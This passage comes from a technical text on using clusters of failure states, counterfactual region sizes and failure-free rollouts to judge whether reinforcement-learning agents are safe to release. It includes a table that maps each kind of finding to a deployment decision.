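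The Taxi results show that a small region can be correct. Picking up the passenger makes sense only where the passenger is, so the trained agent's region contains only states that differ in destination. The untrained agent had a larger region for an action that was plainly wrong. Region sizes are therefore comparable only between states where the agent should behave similarly.

To check a flagged cluster, the analyst could compare its regions with those of unflagged states in which the agent takes the same action. Much smaller regions in the flagged cluster would suggest that the agent's decisions there are unstable, and this evidence would come from a different source than the clusters. Regions of normal size would not show that the cluster is safe, because an agent that consistently brakes too late makes the same mistake across a large region. The method needs a deterministic policy and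 a state that divides into discrete factors, so it suits small grid worlds much better than camera images. In larger environments, the analyst can stop the search at the nearest counterfactuals, which gives the smallest changes that alter the agent's action but not the full size of the region.

### Choosing what to do

Once the tests are complete, different findings support different decisions:

| Finding | Decision it supports |
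|---|---|
| The cluster's high failure rate disappears on new rollouts | Drop the warning and continue with other tests |
| The rate stays high, but few rollouts visit the cluster | More testing from its states before deciding |
| Failures occur in conditions that operators can recognise and avoid | Restricted use that excludes those conditions |
| The alarm comes early, false alarms are tolerable and a backup prevents most failures | A runtime monitor, tested together with the backup |
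| Failures follow from a wrong cue or a gap in training | Retraining, followed by a new analysis |
| Failures are severe and no restriction or backup prevents enough of them | Delay |
| No cluster has a high failure rate | No change; base the decision on the other tests |

The overall failure rate still matters after the analyst has dealt with a cluster. Even a perfect repair of cluster C in the earlier example would leave a failure rate of 3.8%, so the agent would still not be ready for release if the developer had set a limit of 1%.

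Restricting an agent's use works only to the extent that operators can recognise the restricted conditions. Operators of a delivery robot can tell when it is raining heavily, but they can't see when the robot's features are near cluster centre 17. A restriction based on the features therefore needs an automatic monitor, which needs its own test for false alarms and lead time.

Finding no risky cluster is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because its features may not represent the danger, or the recorded runs may never have reached it. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one agent in five has a serious fault, and that the analysis finds a risky cluster in 40% of the faulty agents and, by mistake, in 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 agents, 120 faulty and 720 sound ones would pass. An agent that passed would still have a 14% chance (120/840) of having a serious fault, compared with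 20% before the analysis. A developer who knew the real rates could do the same calculation, but measuring them would require applying the method to many agents with known faults. Failure-free rollouts give firmer evidence. About 3,000 independent ones put a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate under the tested conditions, whatever the clusters look like.

Published cluster analyses offer little precedent for release decisions. Remman and Lekkas, Mathes and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all studied agents in games or small simulations, so nobody had to decide whether to release them. Zolfagharian and colleagues cite two automotive safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, to support monitoring a system while it runs, but note that these standards don't explicitly address agents trained by reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to use clusters as safety evidence for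 a vehicle controlled by such an agent would therefore have to show separately that the warning works for that agent and in the conditions it will meet.
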